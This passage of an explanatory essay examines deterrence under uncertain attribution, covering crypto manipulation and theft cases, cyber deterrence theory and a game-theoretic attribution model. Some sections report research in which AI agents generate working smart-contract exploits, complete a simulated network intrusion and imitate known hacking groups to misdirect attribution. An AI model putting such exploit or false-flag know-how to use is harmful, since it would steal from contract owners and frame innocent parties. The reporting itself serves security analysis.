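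The criminal case went much more slowly. DL News described it as the first prosecution to centre on MEV. A month-long trial ended in November 2025 with a deadlocked jury, and the brothers then asked the judge to throw out the charges. DL News' *MEV bros point to Eisenberg acquittal in high-stakes hearing* reports that their lawyers cited the case of Avraham Eisenberg. Eisenberg had taken about $110 million from the trading platform Mango Markets in 2022, announced publicly that he had done it and called it a profitable trading strategy. A jury convicted him, but a judge threw out the verdict in May 2025.

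On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the Peraire-Bueno brothers because prosecutors had not shown that the brothers made a material misrepresentation, which the fraud charges required. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she added that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". She did not decide whether the brothers' conduct was moral or whether it broke some other law. Prosecutors cannot appeal, because the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977) that an acquittal by a judge after a jury has deadlocked is final.

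Investigators had therefore identified the brothers despite the speed of the act and the anonymity of the addresses, yet the brothers still escaped conviction. Their two and a half years of facing prison may deter others, though a trader considering a similar scheme now knows that one court found no fraud in theirs. Coscia's trades were just as fast, but he made them on an exchange where Congress had banned what he did.

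### Stolen billions and frozen coins

The largest blockchain thefts begin with attacks on people and computers inside a company rather than on a flawed smart contract. On 21 February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion in ether from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. They had broken into the computer of a developer at the company that made the software Bybit used to approve transfers. Bybit's staff then approved what looked like a routine transfer. The FBI publicly blamed North Korean hackers five days after the theft.

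This quick attribution did little to recover the money, because tracing stolen funds doesn't stop them from moving; someone with control over them has to do that. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive said that about 69 per cent of the funds were still traceable, 28 per cent could no longer be traced, and exchanges and other companies had frozen less than 4 per cent.

An even larger theft followed on 29 October 2026, when hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. That was more than twice the $2.9 billion that the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs counted across nearly 150 thefts in all of 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026). The hackers had taken over the system that authorises Binance's transactions, and most of the money left in about 20 minutes.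 Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) adds that unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours. A committee could not have acted within 20 minutes, but people could have intervened during the remaining hours to save some of the money.

The hackers spent months preparing the theft. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that the breach began in June, when a Binance engineer tried to install a popular AI coding tool and downloaded malicious software. The security team found the software and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned enough about the development team to continue. They later used fake job interviews and a compromised internal AI tool. Binance had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts that year. It may have detected the theft itself quickly, but it had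 missed chances to stop it over several months.

Two days after the theft, the FBI attributed it to TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it also held responsible for the Bybit theft, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026). North Korea denied involvement. Several analysis companies had already noticed similarities to the group's earlier attacks, so past conduct could help identify the thieves even though they used new addresses.

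Binance's losses were easier to contain than Bybit's because about half of the stolen assets were stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. The companies that issue the major stablecoins can freeze them remotely. US investigators say they identified and froze some of the money within minutes. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion by 23 November, and announces a court action to take ownership of $1.1 billion of it. A court in Abu Dhabi had also ordered a freeze on up to $6.5 billion in assets linked to the alleged thieves (Malinga, 2026, *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto*).

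No company issues bitcoin or ether, however, so a court can't order an issuer to freeze them. The day after the theft, TRM Labs estimated that about $2.4 billion in the two currencies was already beyond reach. The police can recover such coins only if they obtain the private keys or if the thief sends the coins to an exchange willing to help. The hackers also seem to have automated the movement of the stolen money. The analysis company Chainalysis saw thousands of transactions circulate money among the same addresses in a short time, a pattern it had not seen before.

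The freezes and seizures denied the thieves about 46 per cent of the haul. The remaining $3.4 billion was still more than all cryptocurrency thieves combined took in 2025.

### Speed and exposure compared

In the table, time to attribution runs from the act to the first public accusation by an authority. For spoofing cases, the last column gives the gains authorities ordered the trader to surrender.

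| Case | Duration of the act | Time to attribution | Penalty | Recovered or frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia, futures, 2011 | Fractions of a second, repeated for ten weeks | Less than two years | Three years in prison, fines and a trading ban | $1.4 million ordered |
| Sarao, futures, 2010 | More than two hours on the day of the crash | Almost five years | $25.7 million penalty, four months in jail, a year of home detention | $12.9 million ordered |
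| London share races, 2015 | Usually 5 to 10 millionths of a second | Exchange knows the firm at once | None, because the races are legal | Nothing |
| Trading bots, 2023 | 12 seconds | 13 months | About one ether from a deposit; acquitted of all charges | $3 million frozen out of $25 million |
| Euler, 2023 | Minutes | No charges announced | None known | Nearly all of $197 million |
| Bybit, 2025 | Minutes | Five days | None known | Less than 4% of $1.5 billion after two months |
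| Binance, 2026 | Mostly 20 minutes | Two days | None so far | More than $2.9 billion out of $6.3 billion |

The speed of an act is a poor guide to whether the person responsible is punished. Coscia traded far faster than the Binance hackers and went to prison. The authorities took almost five years to accuse Sarao and only two days to accuse North Korea, yet Sarao was the one punished. He had a legal name, a bank account and a home in a country that would extradite him. The North Korean hackers risk little by being identified, because they work for a government that does not intend to hand them over.

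We can't determine from these cases how many thefts the threat of punishment prevented. Traders who decided against spoofing left no record, and uncaught spoofers are missing too. The recorded cases also come from courts and regulators, which publicise their successes. The blockchain cases are famous because the sums were enormous. Victims of ordinary thefts might fare worse, since police are unlikely to put the same effort into recovering $10,000.

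### AI agents that look for flawed contracts

Small thefts matter more once software can search for them cheaply. Smart contracts suit automated search because their code is often public and anyone can test an attack on a private copy of the blockchain. *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025), a study by researchers from Anthropic and the MATS fellowship programme, used such copies to test ten AI models on 405 contracts that thieves had attacked between 2020 and 2025. Together the models produced working attacks on 207 of the contracts, stealing $550 million in simulated money.

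Some of those attacks might have been in the models' training data, so the researchers looked separately at contracts that thieves had attacked after that data ended. The agents still took $4.6 million from these in simulation. The researchers also had two models examine 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, about $1.22 per contract, so it would have made a profit of $218.

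That profit is tiny, but it would rise to about $2,650 if the same search cost 70 per cent less. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published *EVMbench*, a test based on flaws that professional auditors had found in smart contracts. GPT-5.3-Codex carried out 72 per cent of the attacks in the test, compared with 32 per cent for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. The agents were better at exploiting a flaw than at finding every flaw in a contract or fixing one without breaking something else.

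Defenders can run the same searches, but they may earn less from them. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, compared a thief who keeps everything with an honest searcher who gets a 10 per cent reward. If one contract in a thousand has a flaw, the thief breaks even when a flaw is worth about $6,000, while the honest searcher needs one worth about $60,000. A contract's owner has more at stake than a reward and can check the code before putting money into it, but contracts that nobody maintains have no such owner.

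Cheap search also weakens the threat of punishment because it can turn up many thefts too small to investigate individually, a problem that doesn't appear in the famous cases. The two flaws in Anthropic's test were worth less than $2,000 each on average. The authorities spent more than a year building a case over $25 million, and they would not do the same for each of a thousand $2,000 thefts. If one operator committed all thousand, the total of nearly $2 million would be well worth investigating, but someone would have to connect the thefts first. Coscia's trades all ran through accounts in his company's name, whereas a thief on a blockchain can use a new address for each theft.

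## Has the threat of retaliation deterred cyberattacks?

Governments faced nearly anonymous intruders long before the owners of smart contracts did. A state's hackers can route an attack through computers in several other countries, and the victim may need months to identify the state responsible. Strategists have disagreed since the 2000s about whether a threat of punishment can deter such attackers. No cyberattack has caused a national catastrophe, but intrusions are constant. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (Nye, 2017) cites the Pentagon's count of more than 10 million attempts a day to break into its networks.

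### What the victim needs to know and be able to do

Martin Libicki, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, set out three main questions in *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009): whether the victim knows who attacked it, whether it can damage something the attacker values, and whether it can do so repeatedly. The answers were fairly clear for a nuclear attack during the Cold War, but Libicki had doubts about all three for a cyberattack.

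A victim that retaliates against the wrong state makes a new enemy and gives innocent states less reason to refrain from attacks. A victim also has to convince the real attacker that it knows who was responsible. An attacker that thinks the victim is guessing, or is using the attack as a pretext in a trade dispute, has no reason to expect that better behaviour will spare it. Becker proposed heavier penalties to make up for low odds of conviction, but Libicki argued that between states such penalties would look excessive to outsiders, who don't see all the attacks the culprit got away with.

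Libicki was mainly concerned with retaliation by cyberattack. Such an attack can do little damage to a state with few computer networks, and the state can find and fix the flaw that the attack used. According to RAND's *U.S. Must Focus on Protecting Critical Computer Networks from Cyber Attack* (2009), he suggested that the United States might first try diplomacy, economic pressure and prosecution. Unlike hacking tools, sanctions don't stop working when the target fixes a flaw, but the government imposing them still has to say whom it is punishing.

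### How investigators name a culprit

Libicki's first question is about attribution, which *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes as a gradual process on three levels rather than a yes-or-no finding. Technical investigators establish how the intruders got in. Operational analysts use computer evidence and other intelligence to work out what the attack consisted of and what sort of group could have carried it out. At the strategic level, officials judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next, because a log file can show how a program entered a network but not who ordered the attack.

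Early attributions are often wrong. Nye recounts that many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase until the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty* finds that people tend to blame familiar enemies while the facts are unclear.

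Better attribution takes skilled people and time, and more of both when the attacker is careful. Rid and Buchanan observe that there are too many incidents for the available investigators, so how thoroughly one is investigated often depends on the damage it did. But they reject the idea that the attacker has all the advantages, because an investigator may need to find only one mistake. Most of the convincing evidence in their cases came from an operator's carelessness.

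Exposure can hurt an attacker. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report on a hacking unit of the Chinese army. The activity it described stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until nearly 160 days after the report. Two other hacking operations shut down after the company Kaspersky described their methods, although it had not named even a suspected country. Publishing an attacker's tools lets everyone else block them, so this kind of punishment works without attribution. However, the Chinese unit resumed its work, so exposure looks more like a temporary setback than a deterrent.

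### Sony, NotPetya and SolarWinds

In November 2014 hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures and released its private emails, apparently in anger at a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. The FBI blamed North Korea 25 days later. Experts were sceptical until the FBI produced more evidence, according to Edwards and colleagues (2017). Nye adds that the doubts eased after a press leak gave away a sensitive source by suggesting that the United States had access to North Korean networks.

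NotPetya was a destructive program disguised as ransomware. It began spreading on 27 June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and soon crippled companies far outside Ukraine, including the shipping line Maersk. The White House later put the damage at $10 billion. Ukraine's security service accused Russia within days, but Britain and the United States waited until the following February to do so publicly.

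In the SolarWinds case, hackers hid a back door in updates to widely used network software. Customers began installing the updates in March 2020, and nobody noticed the back door until December, when the security company FireEye investigated a breach of its own network. The hackers had used the back door to spy on at least nine US federal agencies. American officials first described them as probably Russian and later named the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

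| Case | Attack visible or disclosed | Public attribution by the US | Delay | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | 24 November 2014 | 19 December 2014 | 25 days | Sanctions on ten people and three organisations; charges against one North Korean in 2018 and two more in 2021 |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018 | 233 days | Sanctions in March 2018; charges against six Russian officers in 2020 |
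| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020 | "Likely Russian" on 5 January 2021; SVR named on 15 April | 23 days, then 123 days | Sanctions and the expulsion of ten diplomats, partly for other Russian actions |

The main weakness was punishment rather than attribution. The United States named a culprit every time, but the punishments were small compared with what the attackers could gain, and the people charged stayed out of reach of American courts. Thirteen months after the Sony sanctions, North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. The FBI also blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft in 2025 and, as ABC News reported, for the Binance theft in 2026. Russia's SolarWinds operation was under way two years after the NotPetya sanctions. In January 2024 Microsoft reported that hackers from Russia's SVR had been reading its senior executives' email.

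Being caught several times did not persuade either country to stop, though both might have done more without the punishments.

A government also has to decide how serious an attack was meant to be. *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'* argues that knowing who attacked isn't enough for a timely and proportionate response, because the effects of cyberattacks are indirect and one operation can serve several purposes. With NotPetya, for example, Russia may have wanted to hurt Ukraine without intending to shut down ports on other continents, and a punishment that fits one of those aims would not fit the other.

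### Why large attacks may be easier to deter

Jon Lindsay's *Tipping the Scales* (2015) argues that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else," to explain why there are so many minor anonymous attacks and so few major ones. In his account, attackers depend on deception. Valuable targets are usually complicated and well defended, so attacking them takes more people, reconnaissance and testing, all of which can expose the attacker. The victim of a serious attack will also work harder to find the culprit and be more willing to retaliate despite the consequences, which makes the threat of retaliation more credible. Attackers who expect this keep their attacks small.

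Suppose an investigation costs 500 and identifies the thief 60 per cent of the time, and the victim then makes the thief lose twice what it took. Victims investigate only if they have lost more than 500. A thief that takes 10,000 from one victim loses 12,000 on average, so the theft doesn't pay. If it instead takes 10 from each of a thousand victims, it gets the same 10,000 and nobody investigates.

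The general pattern fits Lindsay's account, but some large attacks went ahead. The Stuxnet program destroyed more than 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, and most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel, which had much less to fear from Iran than Iran had from them. NotPetya is harder to explain. The attackers may have expected too little damage to make other countries respond, and deterrence can't prevent harm that an attacker doesn't foresee.

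### Dissuasion by other means

Nye thought the debate had concentrated too much on punishment, and he added denial, entanglement and norms as other means of deterrence. Entanglement means the attacker would suffer from the damage it causes, even if nobody retaliates. A Chinese attack on the American power grid, for example, would also harm China's economy. Norms work through reputation, so they need at least some attribution, whereas denial and entanglement need none.

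How well each of these works depends on the attacker. North Korea trades little with the rest of the world and has little to lose from damaging it. The former CIA director Michael Hayden said he worried less about China than about "renegade lower-tier nation-states that have nothing to lose". Norms have had limited success even among states with more to lose. All UN members endorsed a set of rules for responsible conduct in 2021, but CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* finds that agreeing on rules has not been enough to make states follow them.

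China provides Nye's best example of a threat that may have worked. For years American companies complained that Chinese hackers were stealing their commercial secrets. The United States charged five Chinese officers in May 2014 and signalled in the summer of 2015 that sanctions might follow. That September, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal intellectual property for economic advantage. The security company FireEye found that intrusions by Chinese groups fell sharply, but the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. By the end of 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The threat of sanctions may have contributed to a pause, though China was also reorganising its army and fighting corruption at the time.

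### The case for constant contest

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argue in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017) and later work that deterrence is the wrong strategy for most of what happens in cyberspace. Deterrence tries to keep opponents apart by threatening force if they make contact, but everyone on the internet is already in contact. In *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), Fischerkeller adds that skilled intruders can hide who they are and have repeatedly gained more from aggression than from restraint.

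A defender that waits to be attacked therefore keeps losing small amounts that add up. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021), in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy*, recommend that the United States look for weaknesses before its opponents can exploit them, and keep exploiting its opponents' weaknesses. They accept that the threat of military retaliation seems to prevent cyberattacks as destructive as an armed attack. But they point out that less destructive attacks on American interests grew in number and sophistication during 15 years when official policy was to deter them.

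Several US senators instead concluded from the same record that their country had never made a proper threat. Its warnings were vague. After SolarWinds, the White House reserved the right to respond "at a time and manner of our choosing". Fischerkeller and Harknett reply that the vagueness was deliberate, and that officials had defended it for years as a way to stop attackers operating just below a stated limit. A clear threat might still have failed, because Washington might not have wanted to carry it out over a stolen database, and Moscow would have known that.

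Perkovich (2022), in *Prescribing a New Paradigm for Cyber Competition*, finds the diagnosis by Fischerkeller, Harknett and their co-author Emily Goldman persuasive but their remedy weak. They hoped that years of contest would establish which targets are off limits. Perkovich sees no reason why Russia, Iran or North Korea would accept those limits, since these countries' intrusions leave them better off. The SolarWinds operation also raises doubts about the theory, because the back door went unnoticed for nine months in 2020 even though US Cyber Command had adopted persistent engagement in 2018.

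Governments now use both denial and punishment. The White House's cyber strategy of March 2026 made shaping adversaries' behaviour its first aim and promised offensive as well as defensive operations. The European Union has extended its legal framework for sanctions against hackers until 2028. A Japanese law of May 2025 lets the police and the armed forces break into servers that are being used for an attack and disable them. This works more like denial than punishment, because it requires finding the machine, which is usually much easier than proving who gave the order. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) argues that defence alone is inadequate and calls for real consequences for states, companies and individuals.

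### Why the lack of a catastrophe proves little

People have warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the 1990s. The fact that none has happened is only weak evidence that deterrence works, because rare events are often absent by luck. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack would be 3 per cent a year without deterrence and 1 per cent with it. The chance of thirty years without such an attack would then be about 40 per cent without deterrence and 74 per cent with it, which is less than twice as high.

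Attackers may also hold back because they can't be sure what a cyberattack will do. As Nye points out, networks are complicated and the victim may fix the flaw first. The war in Ukraine gives this explanation some support. Russia had strong reason to use its best tools against a country it was already bombing, but six months into the invasion, Perkovich found that cyber operations did not appear to have been decisive.

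States may not want a catastrophe either. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that in fairly peaceful times cyber operations act as a pressure-release valve, because they let leaders act without killing anyone. On this view, small attacks partly explain why there are no large ones, and a government that deterred the small attacks might face more dangerous responses.

Even a single threat can be hard to assess. Obama reportedly warned Putin in September 2016 about interfering in the American election, and his administration sent another warning eight days before the vote. Russian hacking seemed to slow, and the administration called this a success. Critics replied that the Russians had already got what they wanted.

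### What carries over to AI agents

The state cases involved espionage and sabotage more than theft, and the attackers had powerful governments to protect them. A private operator who steals through an AI agent has no such protection if the police identify them. In that respect, deterrence should work better against ordinary thieves than against Russia or North Korea.

Lindsay's reasoning is less encouraging, because agents can easily carry out many small thefts. The thousand thefts of 10 in the earlier example would more than justify one investigation costing 500 if someone could link them, but investigating them separately would cost 500,000.

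Investigators often link attacks by their style, but AI may make styles harder to tell apart. Libicki expected a state's hackers, unlike freelancers, to have a stock of new techniques, work methodically and cover their targets around the clock. An agent can give a lone criminal all of these abilities. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, report that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, completed all 32 steps of a simulated network intrusion in a British government test. When many attackers rent the same model, investigators may learn more from similar methods about which model was used than about who used it.

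Counting accounts can also mislead investigators about how many people are involved. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and had more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days. About 17,000 people controlled them, an average of nearly ninety accounts each. An investigator who could connect accounts to operators would have about a ninetieth as many suspects as one who could see only the accounts.

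AI should also make investigation cheaper. In August 2025 Microsoft described Project Ire, a prototype that analyzes unknown software to decide whether it is malicious. In a test on about 4,000 files that the company's other automated tools had failed to classify, nearly nine in ten of the files it flagged were malicious, but it caught only about a quarter of all the malicious files. Newer models can presumably do better. If the cost of an investigation fell from 500 to 5, even a victim who had lost 10 would have reason to investigate. The thief could respond by taking 4 at a time, as long as each theft cost it less than 4.

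Forecasts differ because these effects work against each other. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, reviewed dozens of arguments about cyber conflict and found no single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, warn that confident attribution could become impossible, either because AI-designed attacks are hard to trace or because AI floods investigators with false information. They present this as a scenario and don't estimate how likely it is.

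Rid and Buchanan would probably expect the technical part of attribution to speed up the most. Deciding who was responsible and convincing others depend on judgement and trust as well as computing power. A faster investigation may not help much if it still leaves several plausible suspects. In the model from *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, attackers are more willing to attack when suspicion falls on someone else.

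## What does uncertain attribution do to deterrence?

A victim that is unsure who attacked it may let the culprit go or punish somebody innocent. Anyone thinking of attacking can anticipate both mistakes, so uncertainty also changes how often attacks happen. In 2020 Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky modelled this problem in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. They had states and hackers in mind, but the model applies whenever one defender faces several possible attackers and has unreliable evidence about which of them attacked.

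### Three kinds of error

In a detection failure, the victim does not notice that an attack has occurred. For more than a year, Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage for the centrifuge failures that Stuxnet caused.

In a false alarm, the victim perceives an attack when none has occurred. Before the 2018 midterm elections, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The intruders turned out to be hackers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired to simulate a Russian attack.

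In a misidentification, the victim notices an attack and blames the wrong party. In 1998 the US Department of Defense blamed Iraq for intrusions into its networks, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the intrusions seemed to originate. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

A detection failure spares the guilty and a false alarm can hurt the innocent, while a misidentification can do both.

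### The defender's rule and the attacker's rule

In the model, at most one attacker, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which represents all its evidence, such as the location of the servers and the style of the code. One possible signal looks like normal activity, and the defender never retaliates after seeing it. After any other signal, the defender can retaliate against one suspect, several or none.

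Retaliating against a guilty attacker brings the defender a gain of y. It might stop an attack that is still under way, build a reputation for hitting back or satisfy a desire for revenge. Retaliating against an innocent party brings the same gain but also a cost, which the model sets at 1. If the defender thinks a suspect is guilty with probability β, it expects to pay that cost with probability 1 − β, so it retaliates when

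y > 1 − β

A defender with a gain of 0.25 therefore has to be more than 75 per cent sure.

The attacker compares its benefit from attacking, x, with the cost of suffering retaliation, which the model also sets at 1. It attacks when

x > Σ (aₛ − bₛ) × rₛ

Here aₛ is the chance of signal s if the potential attacker attacks, bₛ is the chance of the same signal if nobody attacks, and rₛ is the chance that the defender retaliates against it after signal s. The sum is over all signals. The potential attacker attacks if the benefit exceeds the extra chance of punishment that attacking brings.

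The threat of punishment deters an agent from raiding only if raiding makes punishment more likely. In the earlier example, a raider faced a 36 per cent chance of punishment, so deterring a raid worth 100 required a threatened loss of 278. If an agent that never raids still has a 16 per cent chance of being punished by mistake, raiding adds only 20 percentage points, and the loss needed rises to 500. If the chance is 36 per cent either way, no threatened loss is large enough to deter the raid.

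### How one attacker emboldens the others

How suspicious a possible attacker looks depends partly on the evidence and partly on how often each possible attacker attacks. Suppose there are two possible attackers, A and B, and no false alarms. B's attacks leave a certain kind of evidence 80 per cent of the time, and A's attacks leave it 20 per cent of the time. If both attack equally often and the defender finds that evidence, the probability that B is guilty is 80 per cent. A defender that requires a probability of at least 75 per cent before retaliating will therefore retaliate against B.

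Now suppose A starts attacking four times as often. The same evidence is then equally likely to have come from either of them, so the defender doesn't retaliate. This lowers B's risk of being punished for an attack, so B attacks more too.

B might still suffer more mistaken retaliation overall, because there are more attacks that the defender could blame on it. But B can't prevent that by holding back, so the risk that matters to its decision is the added chance of punishment from its own attack.

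The 2020 model always has a single equilibrium, rather than a peaceful one and another in which everyone attacks because everyone else does. Some models of crime waves have both, because more crime strains the police and makes further crime safer. In the 2020 model, suspicion depends on how often attackers attack relative to one another, so if all of them double their attacks, none is better hidden among the rest. They all look slightly more suspicious, because false alarms make up a smaller share of alarms.

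The proof uses the same idea. If there were a second equilibrium with more attacks, some attacker's attack rate would be higher by the largest proportion. That attacker would look at least as suspicious after every signal as in the first equilibrium, so it would face at least as much retaliation and have no reason to attack more. This contradicts the assumption that its attack rate is higher.

The equilibrium also narrows the differences in how readily attackers attack. If the evidence is no better at identifying one attacker than another, those that gain most from attacking attract the most suspicion, so they wait for more valuable opportunities. A defender that blamed the most aggressive attacker for every attack would let the others attack without risking retaliation.

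### Better detection that leads to more attacks

Some improvements in evidence always strengthen deterrence in the model. Reducing false alarms makes the remaining alarms more convincing, so the defender is more willing to act on them. It also means that an agent reduces its risk of retaliation more by holding back. Detecting more attacks helps if the defender always identifies the culprits in the newly detected ones, or if the defender's ability to tell attackers apart stays the same.

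Detecting attacks can backfire when the attackers are hard to identify. In the paper's first example, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Israel has an opportunity to attack a third of the time, Saudi Arabia does a third of the time, and neither does the rest of the time. Iran needs to be more than 75 per cent sure before it retaliates. The table gives the chance of each signal before and after Iran gets better at detecting Israeli attacks.

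| What happened | No alarm | Alarm 1 | Alarm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacked | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia attacked | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Israel attacked (before) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israel attacked (after) | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Israel's benefit from attacking is 1 with probability 4/5 and otherwise 1/2. Saudi Arabia's benefit is 1 or 1/4, with equal probability. In the original equilibrium, each attacks only when its benefit is 1, so Israel takes 4/5 of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia takes 1/2. After alarm 1, the probability that Israel is guilty is

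(4/5 × 2/3) / (4/5 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 16/21

That is about 76 per cent, just enough for Iran to retaliate against Israel. Alarm 2 can only mean a Saudi attack, so Iran retaliates against Saudi Arabia. Israel therefore faces a 2/3 chance of punishment if it attacks, and Saudi Arabia faces a 1/3 chance, which is enough to deter both when the benefits of attacking are low.

After the improvement, Iran detects every Israeli attack, but a third of them set off alarm 2. At the old attack rates, an attack that set off alarm 2 would be Israeli with probability 8/13 and Saudi with probability 5/13. Neither reaches 75 per cent, so Iran stops retaliating after alarm 2. Saudi Arabia then no longer risks retaliation and attacks at every opportunity. A larger share of the attacks that set off alarm 1 are now Saudi, which lowers the probability that Israel is guilty from 16/21 to 8/13, or about 62 per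 cent. Iran therefore stops retaliating after alarm 1 too, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

The attack probabilities have risen from 4/5 and 1/2 to 1 and 1. Counting the times when nobody has an opportunity, the overall chance of an attack rises from 43 to 67 per cent. Iran would be better off going back to missing a third of Israel's attacks. The model shows more generally that if the defender detects an attack but isn't sure enough to punish the attacker, missing that attack would be better for deterrence, because detecting it makes the evidence against others less clear.

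### A clue whose absence is reassuring

Extra evidence can also backfire when there is only one suspect. In the paper's second example, the attacker always has an opportunity to attack, and its benefit from attacking is 1/3. The defender retaliates if it is more than half sure that an attack took place. An alarm goes off with probability 3/4 after an attack and 1/4 when nothing has happened.

Neither side can settle on a fixed policy. If the attacker never attacked, the defender would ignore every alarm, and attacking would be safe. If it always attacked, the defender would retaliate after every alarm. Attacking would then raise the chance of punishment by 1/2, which is more than it is worth. So the attacker attacks with some probability p, at which an alarm leaves the defender exactly half sure:

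(3/4)p / [(3/4)p + (1/4)(1 − p)] = 1/2

This gives p = 1/4. The defender retaliates after two thirds of alarms, so attacking raises the chance of punishment by (3/4 − 1/4) × 2/3 = 1/3, which equals the attacker's benefit.

Then the defender learns to recognise a piece of code that only this attacker uses. It finds the code after a quarter of attacks and never otherwise. An alarm without the code now has a probability of 1/2 after an attack and still 1/4 when nothing has happened. If the attacker kept attacking a quarter of the time, such an alarm would leave the defender only 40 per cent sure, because a real attack might well have left the code behind. The defender would retaliate only when it found the code. The attacker would then face a 1/4 chance of punishment for a benefit of 1/3, so it would attack more often. Attacks rise until an alarm without the code leaves the defender half sure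 again:

(1/2)p / [(1/2)p + (1/4)(1 − p)] = 1/2

This simplifies to 4p = 1 + p, so p = 1/3. The defender now retaliates every time it finds the code and after a third of the other alarms. The extra chance of punishment is 1/4 + (1/2 − 1/4) × 1/3, which is again 1/3.

With these numbers, the defender loses more from the additional attacks than the little it gains from retaliating with certainty when it finds the code. This holds as long as it would rather avoid an attack than suffer one and avenge it, which the model assumes throughout.

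Both examples depend on attackers knowing what the defender can detect. A defender that improves its evidence in secret can't end up worse off, because attackers don't change their behaviour and its retaliation becomes more accurate. The paper treats complete secrecy as unrealistic. A marketplace that announced its new monitoring tools to every agent would be closer to the examples.

### One culprit among a hundred suspects

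The paper doesn't analyse large groups of suspects, but its rule for retaliation applies to them directly. Suppose 100 agents had access to an account, one of them emptied it, and the evidence fits all of them equally well. Each then has a 1 per cent chance of being guilty. The victim retaliates against any one of them only if its gain from retaliating is at least 99 per cent of the loss from hitting an innocent agent. With two suspects, 50 per cent would be enough.

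Hitting all 100 agents would certainly punish the thief, but it would also punish 99 innocent agents. The victim would receive the gain from retaliating 100 times and incur the loss from hitting an innocent agent 99 times, so it would benefit overall only under the same 99 per cent condition. If other thieves keep triggering such collective punishment, a well-behaved agent has less reason to stay honest, because it is punished anyway.

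A victim also needs stronger evidence when there are more suspects. If it requires 75 per cent certainty and has two equally likely suspects, it needs a clue that is three times as likely to appear if one of them did it as if the other did. With 100 equally likely suspects, the clue must be 297 times as likely to appear if a particular agent did it as if any other did. A clue just strong enough for two suspects would leave the most likely of 100 suspects with a probability of guilt of only about 3 per cent.

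### Who gets framed

A false flag is an attack made to look like someone else's work. According to American officials, Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, attacked computer systems during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics and used North Korean internet addresses to shift suspicion to North Korea, which was already notorious for hacking Sony.

In an extension of the model, one attacker can imitate the others. Other things being equal, it prefers to imitate attackers that attack often, because a defender readily believes they are guilty. It also prefers those whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify. When such an attacker strikes, the evidence usually implicates it and seldom anyone else, so evidence against it is especially convincing and the imitator attracts less suspicion. An agent whose distinctive style makes it easy to catch may therefore also be an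 attractive target for framing.

AI may make it easier to imitate other hacking groups. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had AI agents imitate five known groups in a simulated company network, and 55 to 80 per cent of the techniques the agents used matched those groups' documented habits.

### Deciding on retaliation in advance

So far the defender has decided what to do after seeing the evidence. By then the attack has happened, so the defender ignores how a tougher policy would have affected the attacker. If the defender can commit to a policy beforehand, it retaliates more after at least some signals, and every attacker attacks less or the same amount.

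The paper's third example shows that the best policy isn't tougher in every case. A single attacker has a chance to attack half the time, and its benefit from attacking is 1/4 or 1 with equal probability. One signal is ambiguous and appears with probability 1/3 whether or not there was an attack. Another is strong evidence of an attack and appears with probability 1/2 after an attack and 1/6 otherwise. The defender's gain from retaliating is 1/5 or 3/5, also with equal probability. The last row of the table is the defender's average loss, which counts an attack or a mistaken retaliation as 1 each and subtracts the gains from retaliating.

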